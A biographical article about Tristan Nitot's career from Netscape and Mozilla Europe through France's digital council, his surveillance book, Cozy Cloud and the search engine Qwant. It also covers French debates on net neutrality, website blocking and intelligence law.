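# Tristan Nitot: a career from Netscape and Mozilla Europe to Qwant and sustainable digital work

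## Netscape and Mozilla Europe, 1997 to 2015

Tristan Nitot (born 19 October 1966 in Suresnes, near Paris) is a French software advocate, author and blogger. He co-founded and chaired Mozilla Europe, the European affiliate of the project that makes the Firefox web browser, and later ran the search engine Qwant for a time. France's national ethics committee, the CCNE, lists him as a member of the country's digital ethics committee and calls him an "entrepreneur, author and hacktivist".

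Nitot studied computing at the École supérieure d'informatique (SUPINFO) in Paris and took a master's degree in management at the business school ESCP, according to *Tristan Nitot*, his 2011 speaker profile for FOSDEM, a Brussels conference for free-software developers. His CV begins in April 1992, with a job as technical manager of a computer security start-up. In May 1993 he joined PartnerSoft, a Paris company that sold other firms' software, first as a consultant and trainer for a database tool and then as product manager and salesman for another range. He credits himself with the biggest sales contract in PartnerSoft's history. He therefore had both technical training and sales experience when Netscape hired him in May 1997, and most of his work over the next eighteen years was persuasion rather than programming.

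### Free software, open standards and two kinds of sovereignty

Free software is software whose code anyone may read, change and share. "Free" refers to those permissions, not the price. Many people call it open source, but April, a French association that campaigns for free software, avoids that term because it considers "free software" more precise and better at emphasizing the freedoms. Nitot has used both terms.

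Open web standards are published rules for web pages that let any browser display any site. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), an international body, issues many of them, including HTML for a page's structure, CSS for its appearance, and the Document Object Model (DOM) for how scripts find and change parts of the page. A browser does not have to be free software to follow these standards. A company can keep its browser's code secret and still comply fully, which is why Nitot could later take pride in improvements to a Microsoft product.

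The word "sovereignty" appears throughout Nitot's career in two senses. User sovereignty is a person's control over their own software and data. A FOSDEM speaker profile from the end of his Mozilla years described him as explaining "how user sovereignty is key for the future society". Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or region to run its digital services without depending on foreign suppliers. A group of free-software advocates used the word this way in *Enjeu de souveraineté numérique, le logiciel libre mérite les moyens* (2021), a Le Monde op-ed asking the French government for a specialised centre of free-software expertise serving all ministries. Nitot later took up this second sense too, for instance in a 2024 talk on European governments' "sovereign suites" of office software, which appears in OW2's conference profile *Tristan Nitot* (2024).

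Digital sovereignty does not always give individuals more control. A ministry that moves its staff's files from an American cloud to a state-run one gains digital sovereignty, but its civil servants have no more control than before. Free software can serve both aims, since citizens and governments have the same right to inspect the code and run their own copy. During his years at Mozilla, Nitot was concerned with the user rather than the state, which is unsurprising given that his employer was the affiliate of a Californian foundation.

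### Selling Netscape, then the standards

Netscape made the first web browser to reach a mass public, but by 1997 it was losing ground to Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Nitot's CV lists three jobs at Netscape, though short biographies usually mention only two, product marketing and developer relations. He began in May 1997 with press relations and then marketing for France, arranging interviews with executives such as co-founder Marc Andreessen and demonstrating products to journalists. In July 1998 he became product marketing manager for Southern Europe, which included France, Italy, Spain, Israel and Switzerland. He ran seminars and press events for the whole product range, and told the American head office what those markets needed so it could decide which features and translations to prioritize.

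In June 2001 Nitot moved from marketing to the group that built the browser, as Technology and Standards Evangelist for Europe. In the software industry, an evangelist is an employee who persuades outside developers to adopt a technology. Nitot promoted Gecko, the engine that Netscape's newer browsers used to display web pages, and pressed website owners, including Netscape's parent company AOL, to follow web standards. This mattered commercially because so many people used Internet Explorer by then that many site authors tested their pages only in that browser.

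A small example shows what went wrong. Suppose a page has a menu that should open on a click. An author who worked only with Internet Explorer could write:

`document.all.menu.style.visibility = "visible";`

Here `document.all` is Microsoft's own catalogue of everything on the page. The Gecko browsers of 2002 had no such catalogue, so the script stopped with an error at that line and the menu stayed shut. A visitor with Netscape 7 saw a page that looked normal and did nothing. The W3C's standard way of doing the same job is:

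`document.getElementById("menu").style.visibility = "visible";`

That line worked in Gecko and in Internet Explorer 5 and later. The repair took the author almost no effort, but the author had to know that it existed, and the W3C published its rules in technical English.

### OpenWeb and Standblog

OpenWeb was an attempt to give French speakers a resource on web standards in their own language. Nitot co-founded the group in 2002 and its site opened to the public on 21 March 2003, so both years appear as its starting date. *Lancement du site OpenWeb, première ressource francophone sur les standards Web* (Pillard, 2003) announced the launch on LinuxFr, a French free-software news site. The W3C and AFUL, the French-speaking association of Linux and free-software users, backed the project. The site opened with about twenty original articles by working professionals, on subjects from HTML and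 CSS to scripting.

OpenWeb's concerns went beyond Netscape's troubles. It argued that competition between browser makers had forced site authors to test their work in a growing number of browsers, and that standards would spare them this effort, even for browsers that did not exist yet. The group also wanted disabled people to be able to use the web. 2003 was the European year of disability, and OpenWeb built its own site so that they could navigate all of it. It also complained that the W3C's recommendations put professionals off with technical language and too few concrete examples.

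OpenWeb also wrote for managers, to convince them that standards were worth having. Lloyd (2003) highlighted this in *Parlez-vous standards?*, a notice for the Web Standards Project, which campaigned for the same aims in the English-speaking world. The approach made sense because developers who wanted to rewrite a site needed someone to approve the hours. Lloyd found OpenWeb very thorough but, as a partial French speaker, declined to judge the writing. Both notices date from launch day, so they are good evidence of what OpenWeb offered but not of whether it improved French sites.

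Nitot had published on the web since 1996. In 2002 he started Standblog, a French-language blog that his CV describes as dedicated to web standards, browsers and accessibility. By 2011, according to his FOSDEM conference profile, its main subject had become the promotion of open-source software. The profile gave its average readership as 12,000 a day, the same figure as FOSDEM's 2009 page, *Speaker*, so the number is probably a rough one that nobody updated. The blog gave him an audience independent of any employer, and he used it to announce most of his later career changes.

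### How Mozilla Europe began

According to the Mozilla Foundation's *This is who we are*, Netscape released its browser's source code in 1998 under the name Mozilla, and volunteers around the world joined the company's programmers in working on it. Five years later AOL gave up on the browser. Mozilla's own timeline dates the founding of the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit organisation in California, to 15 July 2003, with $2 million in initial funding from AOL's Netscape division. The foundation gave the code a legal home, but most of the people who had worked on it at Netscape, including Nitot, had to look for jobs.

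Nitot described this period in a 2008 interview, ITPro's *Q&A*. He and his colleagues attended a programme for the unemployed, where everyone explained their plans. Theirs was to make a browser, give it away and beat Microsoft. Asked how they would earn money, they replied that they would figure it out. "There was no business plan," he said. He said they were motivated because Microsoft had stopped investing after winning its monopoly, leaving Internet Explorer without improvement for six years while viruses and pop-up windows multiplied. The gap was closer to five years, since Microsoft released version 6 in 2001 and version 7 in 2006, but the complaint was fair.

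Nitot set up Mozilla Europe as an association under the French law of 1901, the usual legal form for non-profit groups in France. It could not distribute profits and was legally separate from the Mozilla Foundation in California. While setting it up, Nitot negotiated an agreement with the foundation. Mozilla Europe became the foundation's first international affiliate, and the foundation kept the Mozilla trademarks.

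At the launch, Mozilla (2004) named Nitot and Peter Van der Beken as founders, with Nitot as president and Van der Beken as technical director. Van der Beken, a Belgian developer, had started on Mozilla as a volunteer and then worked on it for Netscape. The other four board members were the contributors Pascal Chevrel and Olivier Meunier from France, Axel Hecht from Germany and Jan Varga from Slovakia. Meunier had written DotClear, a free blogging program, and Chevrel was known for helping French and Spanish users with technical problems.

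Sources disagree about when Mozilla Europe was founded. FOSDEM's later profile gives 2003, and Nitot's CV lists him as founder and president from December 2003, the month after his Netscape job ended. The launch press release dates the association's establishment to January 2004, while Mozilla's timeline has it "founded" on 17 February 2004. These dates are consistent if Nitot began the work in December, the founders set up the association in January, and they presented it to the public with its website on 17 February. In *Lancement de Mozilla Europe*, posted on LinuxFr that day, Nitot (2004) wrote that the association had "officially" launched at noon, so "launched" describes the February event better than "founded". The association was most likely legally created in January, though only its registration papers could prove it.

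Sources also differ on when he first contributed to Mozilla. On his Mozilla wiki profile, Nitot counts his contributions from 1998, "sometimes as an employee, sometimes as a volunteer". FOSDEM's 2009 and 2011 profiles of him give 2001. He was already marketing Netscape's products when the company opened its code in 1998, and in 2001 he became an evangelist and, according to his CV, a contributor to mozilla.org in his own right. The 1998 date therefore includes the time he spent around the project before becoming a named participant in 2001.

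### A small office and many translators

Nitot, the president of Mozilla Europe, drew no salary from it for more than a year. That changed with the press release *Mozilla Expands International Affiliate In Europe* of 9 May 2005, which announced that he and Van der Beken would work for the association full-time, Nitot on marketing and Van der Beken on the technical side. Firefox had just passed 50 million downloads worldwide. Meunier joined the payroll in mid-2005 to look after the software behind the website, according to Mozilla Europe's 2006 "about" page.

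Mozilla Europe was still tiny when a reporter from the International Herald Tribune visited in July 2006. Its office was a single unmarked room on the fourth floor of a run-down building in central Paris, and Nitot shared the room with two other people. By then users had downloaded Firefox more than 190 million times. "We don't need to impress people with a fancy sales office," Nitot told the reporter, in a passage that mozillaZine's *L'International Herald Tribune visite Mozilla Europe* (2006) reprinted.

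An office of that size could not translate a browser or answer users in twenty countries, so much of the work was finding volunteers and keeping them connected. The first task was translation. Nitot told IT World Canada at the launch that the Mozilla browser already existed in around 60 languages but that the website had fallen behind. The European site opened in English, French, German and Spanish, and grew to 15 languages by May 2005 and 27 by March 2011. The association also helped run an annual European meeting of Mozilla developers, set up an internship programme, and planned to recruit through universities and engineering schools.

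The other half of the job was closer to Nitot's work at Netscape. He dealt with the press and approached companies and public authorities, on the theory that a large organisation would want somebody local to talk to before it installed a free browser on thousands of machines. Mozilla Europe was nine months old when Mozilla's *Open Source Software Driving Innovations in Web Experience* (2004) announced Firefox 1.0 on 9 November 2004. Nitot counts the European launch among his main projects at Mozilla Europe.

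### Firefox's share in Europe

The best series of early figures comes from XiTi Monitor, a French company that measured visits to its customers' websites. Neowin's *Firefox Browser Makes Headway in Europe* reported its figures for 2006 and early 2007. TechSpot reported those for one week of July 2007, when the sample covered nearly 96,000 sites and Internet Explorer still had a 66.5 percent share. BetaNews' *Firefox share up again in Europe* (2008) covered the end of 2007, and Computerworld followed the series through 2008, as Internet Explorer fell below 60 percent. The 2009 figure, reported by ITPro, comes from StatCounter, a different firm with a different sample of sites, so the last row of the table does not continue the XiTi series.

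| Date | Firefox in Europe | Measured by | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | 19.4% | XiTi | Neowin |
| March 2007 | 24.1% | XiTi | Neowin |
| 2–8 July 2007 | 27.8% | XiTi | TechSpot |
| December 2007 | 28% | XiTi | BetaNews |
| August 2008 | 33% | XiTi | Computerworld |
| November 2008 | 31.1% | XiTi | Computerworld |
| March 2009 | 35.05% (Firefox 3 only) | StatCounter | ITPro |

The result for March 2009 made headlines because Firefox 3 had overtaken Internet Explorer 7, although all versions of Internet Explorer together still led by about ten points. Firefox took first place outright in December 2010, again by StatCounter's count, as reported in ITPro's *Mozilla Firefox is Europe's favourite browser*. Internet Explorer had started that year at 44.91 percent. Firefox took the lead partly because Internet Explorer was also losing users to Google's Chrome, released in 2008.

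Local conditions must have had a great deal to do with Firefox's popularity in Europe, whatever Mozilla Europe contributed. Firefox's share was much higher in Europe than in the rest of the world, and XiTi put the worldwide average at about 16.8 percent in the spring of 2007. In a later profile of Nitot, FOSDEM credited his presidency with almost half a billion copies of Mozilla's software in use, 45 percent of them in Europe. But the differences within Europe were larger than the gap between Europe and the world. In December 2007 Firefox's share was near 45 percent in both Finland and Slovenia, while the Netherlands had the lowest share of all. Yet Dutch had been among the first languages that Mozilla Europe planned to add to its website, and its technical director spoke it, while neither Finland nor Slovenia had anyone on the board. An association in Paris could help an existing national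 community of volunteers more easily than it could create one.

Nitot preferred to measure Firefox's success by its effect on Internet Explorer. He told ITPro in 2008 that market share mattered because it could "force Redmond to wake up" (Redmond is Microsoft's home town), and that a better Internet Explorer was "the second Firefox effect", since it improved the web even for people who never installed Firefox. In TechRadar's *The future of Firefox*, he repeated a Mozilla joke that the browser its staff were proudest of was the latest Internet Explorer. The claim is hard to prove for any one feature, but the timing supports it. Microsoft stopped improving its browser while it had no serious competitor, and resumed once Firefox had become one.

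### From president to evangelist

According to FOSDEM's later profile, Mozilla Europe merged with subsidiaries of the Mozilla Foundation in 2011, but according to other accounts it closed on 17 February 2012. Like its founding, its end seems to have happened in two steps. Mozilla set up its own official structure in Paris in late 2011 and took over the association's work. The association, by then inactive, dissolved a few months later, eight years to the day after its launch.

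Nitot stayed on as Principal Mozilla Evangelist, a worldwide role. His job was to explain why a non-profit organisation made browsers and how each piece of technology served that purpose. For Mozilla's developer blog, he interviewed colleagues in a series called "Mission:Mozilla", which *Articles by Tristan Nitot* collects. One of them was Tantek Çelik, who had built a browser engine at Microsoft before joining Mozilla to work on web standards. In 2013 Nitot also joined the Conseil national du numérique, the French government's advisory council on digital policy.

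The largest cause Nitot argued for in these years was Firefox OS, a phone operating system on which every application was written in the languages of the web. In The Irish Times' *'Weird' Mozilla marching into mainstream*, an interview from a 2013 telecoms conference in Montpellier, he argued that developers hated writing an application once for Apple's phones and again, in another language, for Google's Android. If they wrote it for the web instead, it would run on everything. This was the old argument about Internet Explorer applied to phones. Telephone companies such as Telefónica and Deutsche Telekom liked it because it offered them a way around Apple and Google. Firefox OS still failed, and Mozilla stopped selling Firefox OS phones through the carriers in December 2015, after Nitot had left.

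The Irish Times also asked Nitot about Mozilla's funding. Its commercial arm had taken in nearly €230 million the year before, 90 percent of it from Google, which paid for the searches Firefox users made. Nitot saw no difficulty in competing with the company that funded Mozilla, and called its people "kind of the same family". In the same interview he talked about Lightbeam, a Firefox add-on that showed users which companies followed them from site to site. He also described unnamed firms that gave people free email and then read it, knew what they searched for, and had maps of where they went, a description that fitted Google. He did not address Mozilla's awkward position in teaching users about tracking while depending on search revenue from such a company.

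By then Nitot was more interested in surveillance than in browsers. On 3 February 2015 he announced on Standblog, in a post titled "Au revoir Mozilla", that he was leaving. Gavois (2015) reported that day on the French technology site Next INpact that Nitot wanted to devote himself to writing a book and would remain a volunteer. The book, about the mass surveillance of citizens, appeared the following year as *surveillance://*. Although the foundation was only eleven years old, Gavois credited him with 17 years there, counting from the release of Netscape's code in 1998.

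The news puzzled some of his admirers. On LinuxFr, ckiller (2015) wondered in *Tristan Nitot rejoint Cozy Cloud* why anyone would leave an organisation as fine and powerful as Mozilla. That post is dated 11 March, five weeks after the announcement, by which time Nitot had found his next employer. Delsol (2016) later conflated the two events, writing that he had left Mozilla to join the start-up Cozy Cloud. The reason Nitot gave publicly was the book, though he may already have had the job in mind in February.

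## The digital council, the surveillance debate and Cozy Cloud, 2013 to 2018

Nitot joined the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum) while he was still at Mozilla. By the time his term ended in early 2016, he had been at the start-up Cozy Cloud for almost a year. The government created the council, an independent advisory commission, by decree in April 2011, and in December 2012 widened its remit to any question about the effects of digital technology on society and the economy. A decree of 17 January 2013 appointed thirty members, half of them women, for three years. According to the council's *Rapport d'activité 2014-2015*, the members included the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, the director of music and culture at the telephone company Orange, and the founder of Criteo, an advertising company that tracks people from site to site.

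The council's opinions were not binding. The government could consult it on any bill that touched digital matters, but did not have to. A document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, criticises ministers for introducing a military spending bill and a consumer bill without consulting the council, although both directly affected the internet.

### Net neutrality and digital freedoms

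Nitot's first major issue on the council was net neutrality, the principle that telecoms companies should treat all internet traffic equally, whatever its source, destination or content. A provider that slowed down YouTube to favour its own video service would violate this principle. Fleur Pellerin, the minister for the digital economy, asked the council whether French law did enough to protect internet users' freedom of expression. Nitot was one of seven members of the working group that prepared the answer.

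On 1 March 2013, the members of the Conseil national du numérique voted unanimously for an opinion, *Avis net neutralité* (2013), in which they asked Parliament to write neutrality into the 1986 law on freedom of communication as a fundamental principle, with judges directly supervising any restriction. They also wanted indicators to measure how neutral the networks were. This was close to what Nitot had defended at Netscape, that websites should work in every browser, because even a site that does is of little use to people whose provider blocks it. Judging by its title, La Quadrature du Net's *Net Neutrality Neutralised in France?* (2013) was a wary response from a group that campaigns for civil liberties online.

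The government was slow to act on net neutrality, which became binding through a European regulation of November 2015. France's Digital Republic Act of October 2016 then added it to the telecoms code and put the telecoms regulator in charge of enforcement. The principle the council had sought thus became a rule for telecoms companies rather than part of the law on freedom of communication.

The Conseil national du numérique had less success with surveillance. One article of the military spending bill widened the state's access to data held by telecoms and internet companies. The council's *Avis sur les libertés numériques* (2013), dated 6 December, accepted the need to protect national security and prevent terrorism, but objected to changing the existing rules without a broad public debate first. Parliament passed the bill that month. The council had also recommended a general law on digital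 matters, and the government responded by announcing one in January 2014. It eventually became the Digital Republic Act.

### Blocking websites without a judge

In June 2014 the government consulted the council on article 9 of a counter-terrorism bill. The article would let officials order internet providers to block websites that incited or glorified terrorism, without going to a judge first. More and more French citizens were leaving for the war in Syria, and recruiters were using videos and images to win them over. The government argued that it needed to act fast because such material spread quickly and each new copy of a page needed its own court decision.

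The council held about fifteen hearings in three weeks. Its witnesses included the counter-terrorism judge Marc Trévidic, the national intelligence coordinator and several civil liberties groups. The resulting opinion, the Conseil national du numérique's *Avis n°2014-3 sur l'article 9 du projet de loi* (2014), opposed the measure on technical, practical and legal grounds.

The technical objection is that blocking can be bypassed and also affects legal content. Internet providers block a site through the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a site's name into the numerical address of a server. If a provider removes or changes the entry, its customers' browsers can no longer find the site. But the site stays online, and anyone who uses another directory, or a virtual private network that sends traffic through another country, can still read it. DNS blocking also can't target a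 single page, so blocking one page of a large forum means blocking the whole forum. The council cited an American operation against ten child abuse sites that also cut off 84,000 legal sites using the same DNS provider. To block only the offending page, a provider would have to inspect the content of its customers' traffic, which the council thought unacceptable.

The members also rejected the argument that the courts were too slow. Experts had told them that there were between ten and a hundred recruitment sites, few enough for judges to handle. Several counter-terrorism professionals also thought the authorities should weigh the benefit of blocking such a site against the benefit of watching it, and a sudden block could warn suspects that a judge was already investigating them. These points only partly answered the government, because propaganda was far more plentiful than recruitment sites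 and mostly circulated on general platforms and forums, where endless copying was a real problem. But blocking by domain name was even less suited to those platforms and forums because they carried legal and illegal posts side by side.

The bill provided for a magistrate, appointed by the minister of justice, to check the list of blocked addresses. The magistrate would check whether officials had followed the procedure, not whether a site deserved blocking. The council considered this inadequate for an offence as hard to define as glorifying terrorism, where it saw a real risk of punishing opinions.

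As an alternative, the council suggested the system France already used against illegal gambling sites, in which the gambling regulator presents batches of sites to a judge at regular hearings. An emergency procedure could handle the most urgent cases, and a shorter procedure could handle copies of pages that a court had already condemned. The council also asked for a moratorium on new blocking measures while the effectiveness of existing ones was assessed.

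The government kept the measure. In September, *Amendement n° 77* (Tardy, 2014) cited the council's opinion in support of deleting it, but the Assembly rejected the amendment. Parliament passed the law in November. The law replaced the minister's magistrate with a person chosen by the CNIL, France's data protection authority. Officials could still block a site without a judge's prior approval, as the Conseil national du numérique (2017) noted in a later review of its positions.

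### The intelligence law of 2015

Manuel Valls, the prime minister, told the council in October 2014 that he wanted it to jostle the government and be more than just "itching powder", according to the Conseil national du numérique (2016). He gave it good reason to do so on 19 March 2015, when he introduced an intelligence bill, which the government presented as a response to the murders at the magazine Charlie Hebdo that January.

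The case for the bill was partly that it would give the intelligence services the general legal framework they lacked, with a stronger oversight commission and a specialised court to hear disputes. Valls also argued that the services needed new techniques. In his speech to the Assembly on 13 April, as reported in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, he said that when suspects hid or encrypted their messages, the services had to be able to get round this, for instance with hidden microphones. He denied that the bill would put the population under police surveillance. The national human rights commission, the CNCDH (2015), a critic of the bill, could see why France needed a law that strictly controlled intelligence gathering, but objected to the haste.

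The Conseil national du numérique took a similar position in *Renseignement* (2015), a press release issued the day the bill was introduced. The council welcomed the legal framework, the oversight commission and the prospect of a proper debate in Parliament. It objected first that the bill allowed surveillance for purposes as vague as "the prevention of collective violence" and the defence of foreign policy interests. It also wanted the law to state that the intelligence services could intrude on individual freedoms only when there was no other way to proceed.

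The council was most concerned about a system that would run on the networks of telecoms companies and online services, analyse traffic automatically and report "suspicious" behaviour in real time. The council thought this came close to mass surveillance, because the system would look for suspects in everybody's traffic, whereas ordinary wiretapping starts with a suspect.

In the same press release, Nitot himself said the approach had shown its "extreme ineffectiveness" in the United States despite "astronomical" investment, but he gave no figures. The council's report for 2015 gave a reason, the high number of false alarms that such systems produce. As an invented example, if a system watched 50 million people, of whom 5,000 were dangerous, and flagged 99 percent of the dangerous people and 1 percent of the others, it would flag 4,950 dangerous people and 499,950 harmless ones. That is about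 a hundred false alarms for every correct one. Investigators could still use such a list to narrow a search, so "ineffective" may be too strong, but they would have to look into the lives of many innocent people.

Parliament adopted the bill by large majorities, 438 votes to 86 in the Assembly and 252 to 67 in the Senate. The council then sent a note to the Conseil constitutionnel, the court that reviews French laws before they take effect. On 23 July 2015 the judges struck out an emergency procedure that bypassed the prime minister and the rules on international surveillance, but left the automatic detection system in place. The law is dated 24 July. Parliament replaced the international surveillance rules with a separate law that November.

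After the terrorist attacks of November 2015, the government declared a state of emergency. In January 2016, as Nitot's three years on the CNNum were ending, Delsol interviewed him for L'Usine Digitale about security and liberty. He also sat on the CNIL's foresight committee, whose outside experts advise the authority on new uses of personal data. A council for artificial intelligence and digital affairs (CIANum) has since replaced the CNNum, and it published *Souveraineté numérique* in 2026.

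### surveillance://

In 2016, C&F éditions published *surveillance://*, the book Nitot had left Mozilla to write. The title imitates the beginning of a web address. Adrienne Charmet, who had spoken to the council about website blocking on behalf of civil liberties groups, wrote the preface. The book is very short and is written for people who use a phone all day without knowing how much it records. Bortzmeyer, a network engineer who reviewed it that October, thought it would teach specialists nothing but recommended that they give it to their friends.

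Nitot starts with the commercial motive for surveillance, which is, in the phrase that Bortzmeyer picks out, the business model of the web. A smartphone's sensors record where its owner goes and what the owner does, and the phone passes much of this on to companies. Firms such as Google and Facebook offer free services and make money by selling targeted advertising, so they have a reason to collect all the personal data they can, even without a conspiracy with the intelligence services. Most users never notice that they are exchanging their data for the service.

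*Numérique, reprendre le contrôle* (Nitot and Cercy, 2016), a collection of interviews produced for Cozy Cloud, also discusses how states benefit from the data companies have collected. In her foreword, Nina Cercy explains that mass surveillance becomes affordable for a state when a few companies hold most people's emails and photos, and records of their friendships and political interests. The state no longer has to break into millions of separate computers, because it can order those companies to hand over the data, or tap their connections itself. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the American National Security Agency, had revealed in 2013 that the agency did both. On this view, a law that limits the police is only a partial remedy, because the files remain available to the next government or a foreign one.

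Surveillance can do harm even if no official ever looks at the data, because people who know they may be watched tend to become more careful. A woman who wants to read about a disease, a trade union or an extremist movement may decide against it because the search could look bad later. Critics of mass surveillance regard this self-censorship as a threat to democracy as well as to privacy. Nitot's book is meant for readers who do not yet know how closely companies watch them, and telling them could make them more timid. Bortzmeyer sees a related danger, that readers will conclude they can do nothing and give up on privacy.

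That is why much of the book is about remedies. Nitot recommends:

- free software, whose code others can check for hidden tracking;
- paying for services, so that the provider does not depend on selling advertising;
- encryption, which makes intercepted messages unreadable;
- self-hosting, which means keeping one's data on a server of one's own.

He admits that none of these is enough alone and that self-hosting is very difficult for most people. He also tells the makers of alternatives that their products must be as pleasant to use as Google's. His smaller suggestions include blocking Google Analytics, which reports website visits to Google, and buying a personal domain name, which lets people change email provider and keep their address. Some of this takes patience, as making Twitter more respectful of privacy took nine steps.

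Bortzmeyer disagreed with Nitot mainly about which companies deserved praise. He accepted cautious praise for Apple but objected to the praise for Sen.se, whose household sensors sent everything they recorded to the company's servers.

Nitot tells people who say they have "nothing to hide" that everyone has things to hide, and that these things are perfectly legal. Bortzmeyer asks such people for their latest bank statement. This is a good answer to the idea that only criminals need privacy, but it does not address Valls's claim that the law would leave innocent people alone. The council's point about a system that analysed everybody's traffic was a better reply to that claim.

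### An electricity bill in a personal cloud

Nitot announced on 11 March 2015 that he was joining Cozy Cloud, a French start-up, as chief product officer. He was in charge of the product's features and intended users, and was part of the company's management. He also remained a public advocate. In *Tristan Nitot talks about Clouds and the future of privacy*, Nextcloud, another free-software project for storing and sharing files, introduced him as keynote speaker at its conference.

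His essay in the 2016 collection shows what attracted him to the company. He wrote that most people in the West now had three computers: a PC, a smartphone and a cloud, where they kept their email, photos and files. Free software could give them control of the PC, but the cloud was "someone else's computer", running software they could not control, and it held most of their data. If Google or Dropbox closed their account, they would lose access to a large part of their lives.

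A personal cloud is an online server that holds one person's data and applications under that person's control. For example, an electricity bill is normally on the supplier's website and the record of its payment on the bank's, each behind its own password. A Cozy user could install a small program called a connector and give it the password for the supplier's site. The connector then logged in, downloaded the bill and stored it in the user's Cozy. The file application could then display the bill, and a banking application with permission to read both records could match it to the payment. In a similar example in the collection, Cercy says that nobody wants the bank to read their electricity meter, but a person who holds both sets of data can use them together to put money aside for the next bill.

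The electricity supplier still had its own copy of the bill. Otherwise, only the user, anyone the user chose to share it with, and whoever ran the server could see it. As ckiller told LinuxFr's readers, people could host a Cozy themselves. Those who did so at home had no outside host to trust, but they had to install the updates and make the backups. Most people would prefer to let Cozy Cloud do this. The bill was then once again on someone else's computer, by Nitot's own definition, and the user had to trust the company's staff not to look at it and to keep intruders out. Much depended on this trust, because the same server could hold the passwords for the supplier, the telephone company and the bank.

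Cozy Cloud's *General terms of use of Cozy* (2017) defined the company's mission as helping people regain control over their data and over what other companies did with it. The 33-page document included a version in plain language. The French terms carried the motto "You will stay because you can leave". Because the software was open source, dissatisfied customers could move to another server and keep using the same applications, which no Gmail user could do. Customers' ability to leave does not prevent a host from reading their files, but it gives the host a commercial reason to respect their privacy.

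Cozy Cloud also needed other companies to release their customers' data. While Nitot was a member, the CNNum called for a right to data portability in *Ambition numérique*, the report it gave Valls in June 2015. This right would let people move their data from one service to another. The government included portability in its digital bill. Such a right suited Cozy Cloud very well, and the council disclosed Nitot's job there in its published list of members.

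Nitot left Cozy Cloud for the search engine Qwant in 2018. In March 2021, Cozy Cloud lost 43 servers in a fire at a data centre belonging to the French hosting company OVH, but reported no impact on users. It was still adding features to its product, which it now called a personal data platform, and working on a European project to make data easier to move between services.

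## Qwant, 2018 to 2020

On 4 June 2018 Qwant, a French search engine that promised not to track its users, announced that Nitot was joining as vice-president for advocacy. Qwant's *2019 Press Kit* describes his job as promoting "privacy, open source and European digital sovereignty". He now spoke both for users and for a European company that wanted to take business from an American one. The search engine was not open source, so it lacked one of the safeguards Nitot had recommended in *surveillance://*.

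Qwant was founded in 2011 and opened to the public in 2013. The German publisher Axel Springer took a 20 percent stake in 2014, and Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution, invested €15 million in 2017. The European Investment Bank provided another €25 million, according to its own *Qwant did you say*. By early 2019 the company had more than 160 employees and offered separate search engines for children, music and video games alongside its main one.

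### Advertisements for the query, not the person

A page of search results normally mixes organic results, which are the pages the engine's software ranks as most relevant, with paid results, which are advertisements. An advertising platform such as Google Ads or Microsoft Advertising selects the advertisements by auction. Each advertiser chooses which search words to bid on and how much to bid, and usually pays only if somebody clicks.

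Qwant said that it chose advertisements only by the words of the search, a practice the trade calls contextual advertising. A description that Strether (2019) passed on at the website Naked Capitalism adds the user's general location. If a woman in Lyon searched for "winter tyres", she would see advertisements from the garages that had won the bidding for those words. A company that kept a profile of her could also use the fact that she had read about second-hand cars the week before, and could keep showing her tyres for days afterwards. By either account of Qwant's method, her search would not affect the advertisements she saw the next day.

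Nitot argued that the idea was neither new nor naive, since Google had served contextual advertisements until 2006, a point Strether repeated. The argument has some merit, because people who type "winter tyres" have already told the engine what they may want to buy, so a search engine gives up less by refusing to profile them than a social network would. But by 2006 Google already had an enormous audience, which Qwant lacked. Qwant took in €11.9 million in 2021 and claimed about 200 million searches a month, or roughly half a cent of revenue per search.

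Contextual advertising also does not solve the older problem of search engines favouring their advertisers. The radio programme that interviewed Nitot in December 2019 cited a 1998 paper in which Google's founders expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Their example was a search for "cellular phone", for which their prototype ranked a study of how phones distract drivers highly. A company that sold advertisements to phone makers would have trouble justifying that result to them, whether or not it knew who was searching. Qwant said it ranked all sites by the same rules, but outsiders could not easily check this.

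Qwant promised privacy, but from mid-2016 it sent data about its users to Microsoft, which supplied its advertisements. The data included the search words, a description of the user's browser and the user's internet address without the last of its four numbers. That left 256 possible addresses, and the browser description could narrow them down further. Microsoft used the data to choose advertisements, count how often they appeared and fill gaps in Qwant's results, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers. Qwant's privacy policy called the data anonymous. The CNIL opened an investigation in 2019 and concluded that the data was only pseudonymous, meaning that someone with more information could still link it to a person.

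The CNIL also found that Qwant had not told users about the advertising purpose. Digital Policy Alert's *France* records that the CNIL formally reminded the company of its legal obligations on 11 February 2025. The transfers had begun two years before Nitot arrived, and nothing links him to the wording of the policy. The transfers fell far short of Google's profiling, but Qwant, which marketed itself on privacy, was wrong to call the data "anonymous".

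### Results from Bing, servers from Microsoft

To answer searches by itself, a company needs a crawler, a program that visits web pages and follows their links. The company uses what the crawler finds to build an index, a catalogue of which words appear on which pages. It then needs software that interprets each query and ranks the matching pages. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reports in its *Décision n° 25-D-08 du 27 novembre 2025* (2025) that smaller search companies estimate the cost at between $40 million and $200 million.

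The cheaper option is search syndication, in which a smaller engine passes each query to a larger one and displays the links it receives under its own name, usually without telling the user where they came from. Under Microsoft's contracts, the partner pays an agreed price per query, and the two companies share the revenue from ad clicks. Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and the German engine Ecosia had syndication agreements with Google or Microsoft.

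Qwant used both Microsoft's search technology and its own. The Autorité de la concurrence dates its use of Microsoft's technology to 2016 and the development of its own to 2017, although the French press had already caught it using Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in February 2013. During state audits in 2019, the share of queries that Bing answered fell from 75 percent in July to 65 percent in September. Qwant said in 2020 that more than half of its web results were its own. But *Qwant cesse de rêver de détrôner Google et affiche de nouvelles ambitions* (Rolland, 2022), based on interviews with the company's new managers for the newspaper La Tribune, reported that Bing was still answering 60 percent of queries in November 2022. Qwant may have counted differently in 2020, but on these figures its reliance on Bing had hardly fallen in three years.

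Qwant depended on Microsoft even more for advertising than for search results. Microsoft's advertising platform brought in more than 90 percent of Qwant's revenue in 2022, so even with a perfect index of its own, the company would still have relied on Microsoft's ad auctions for its income.

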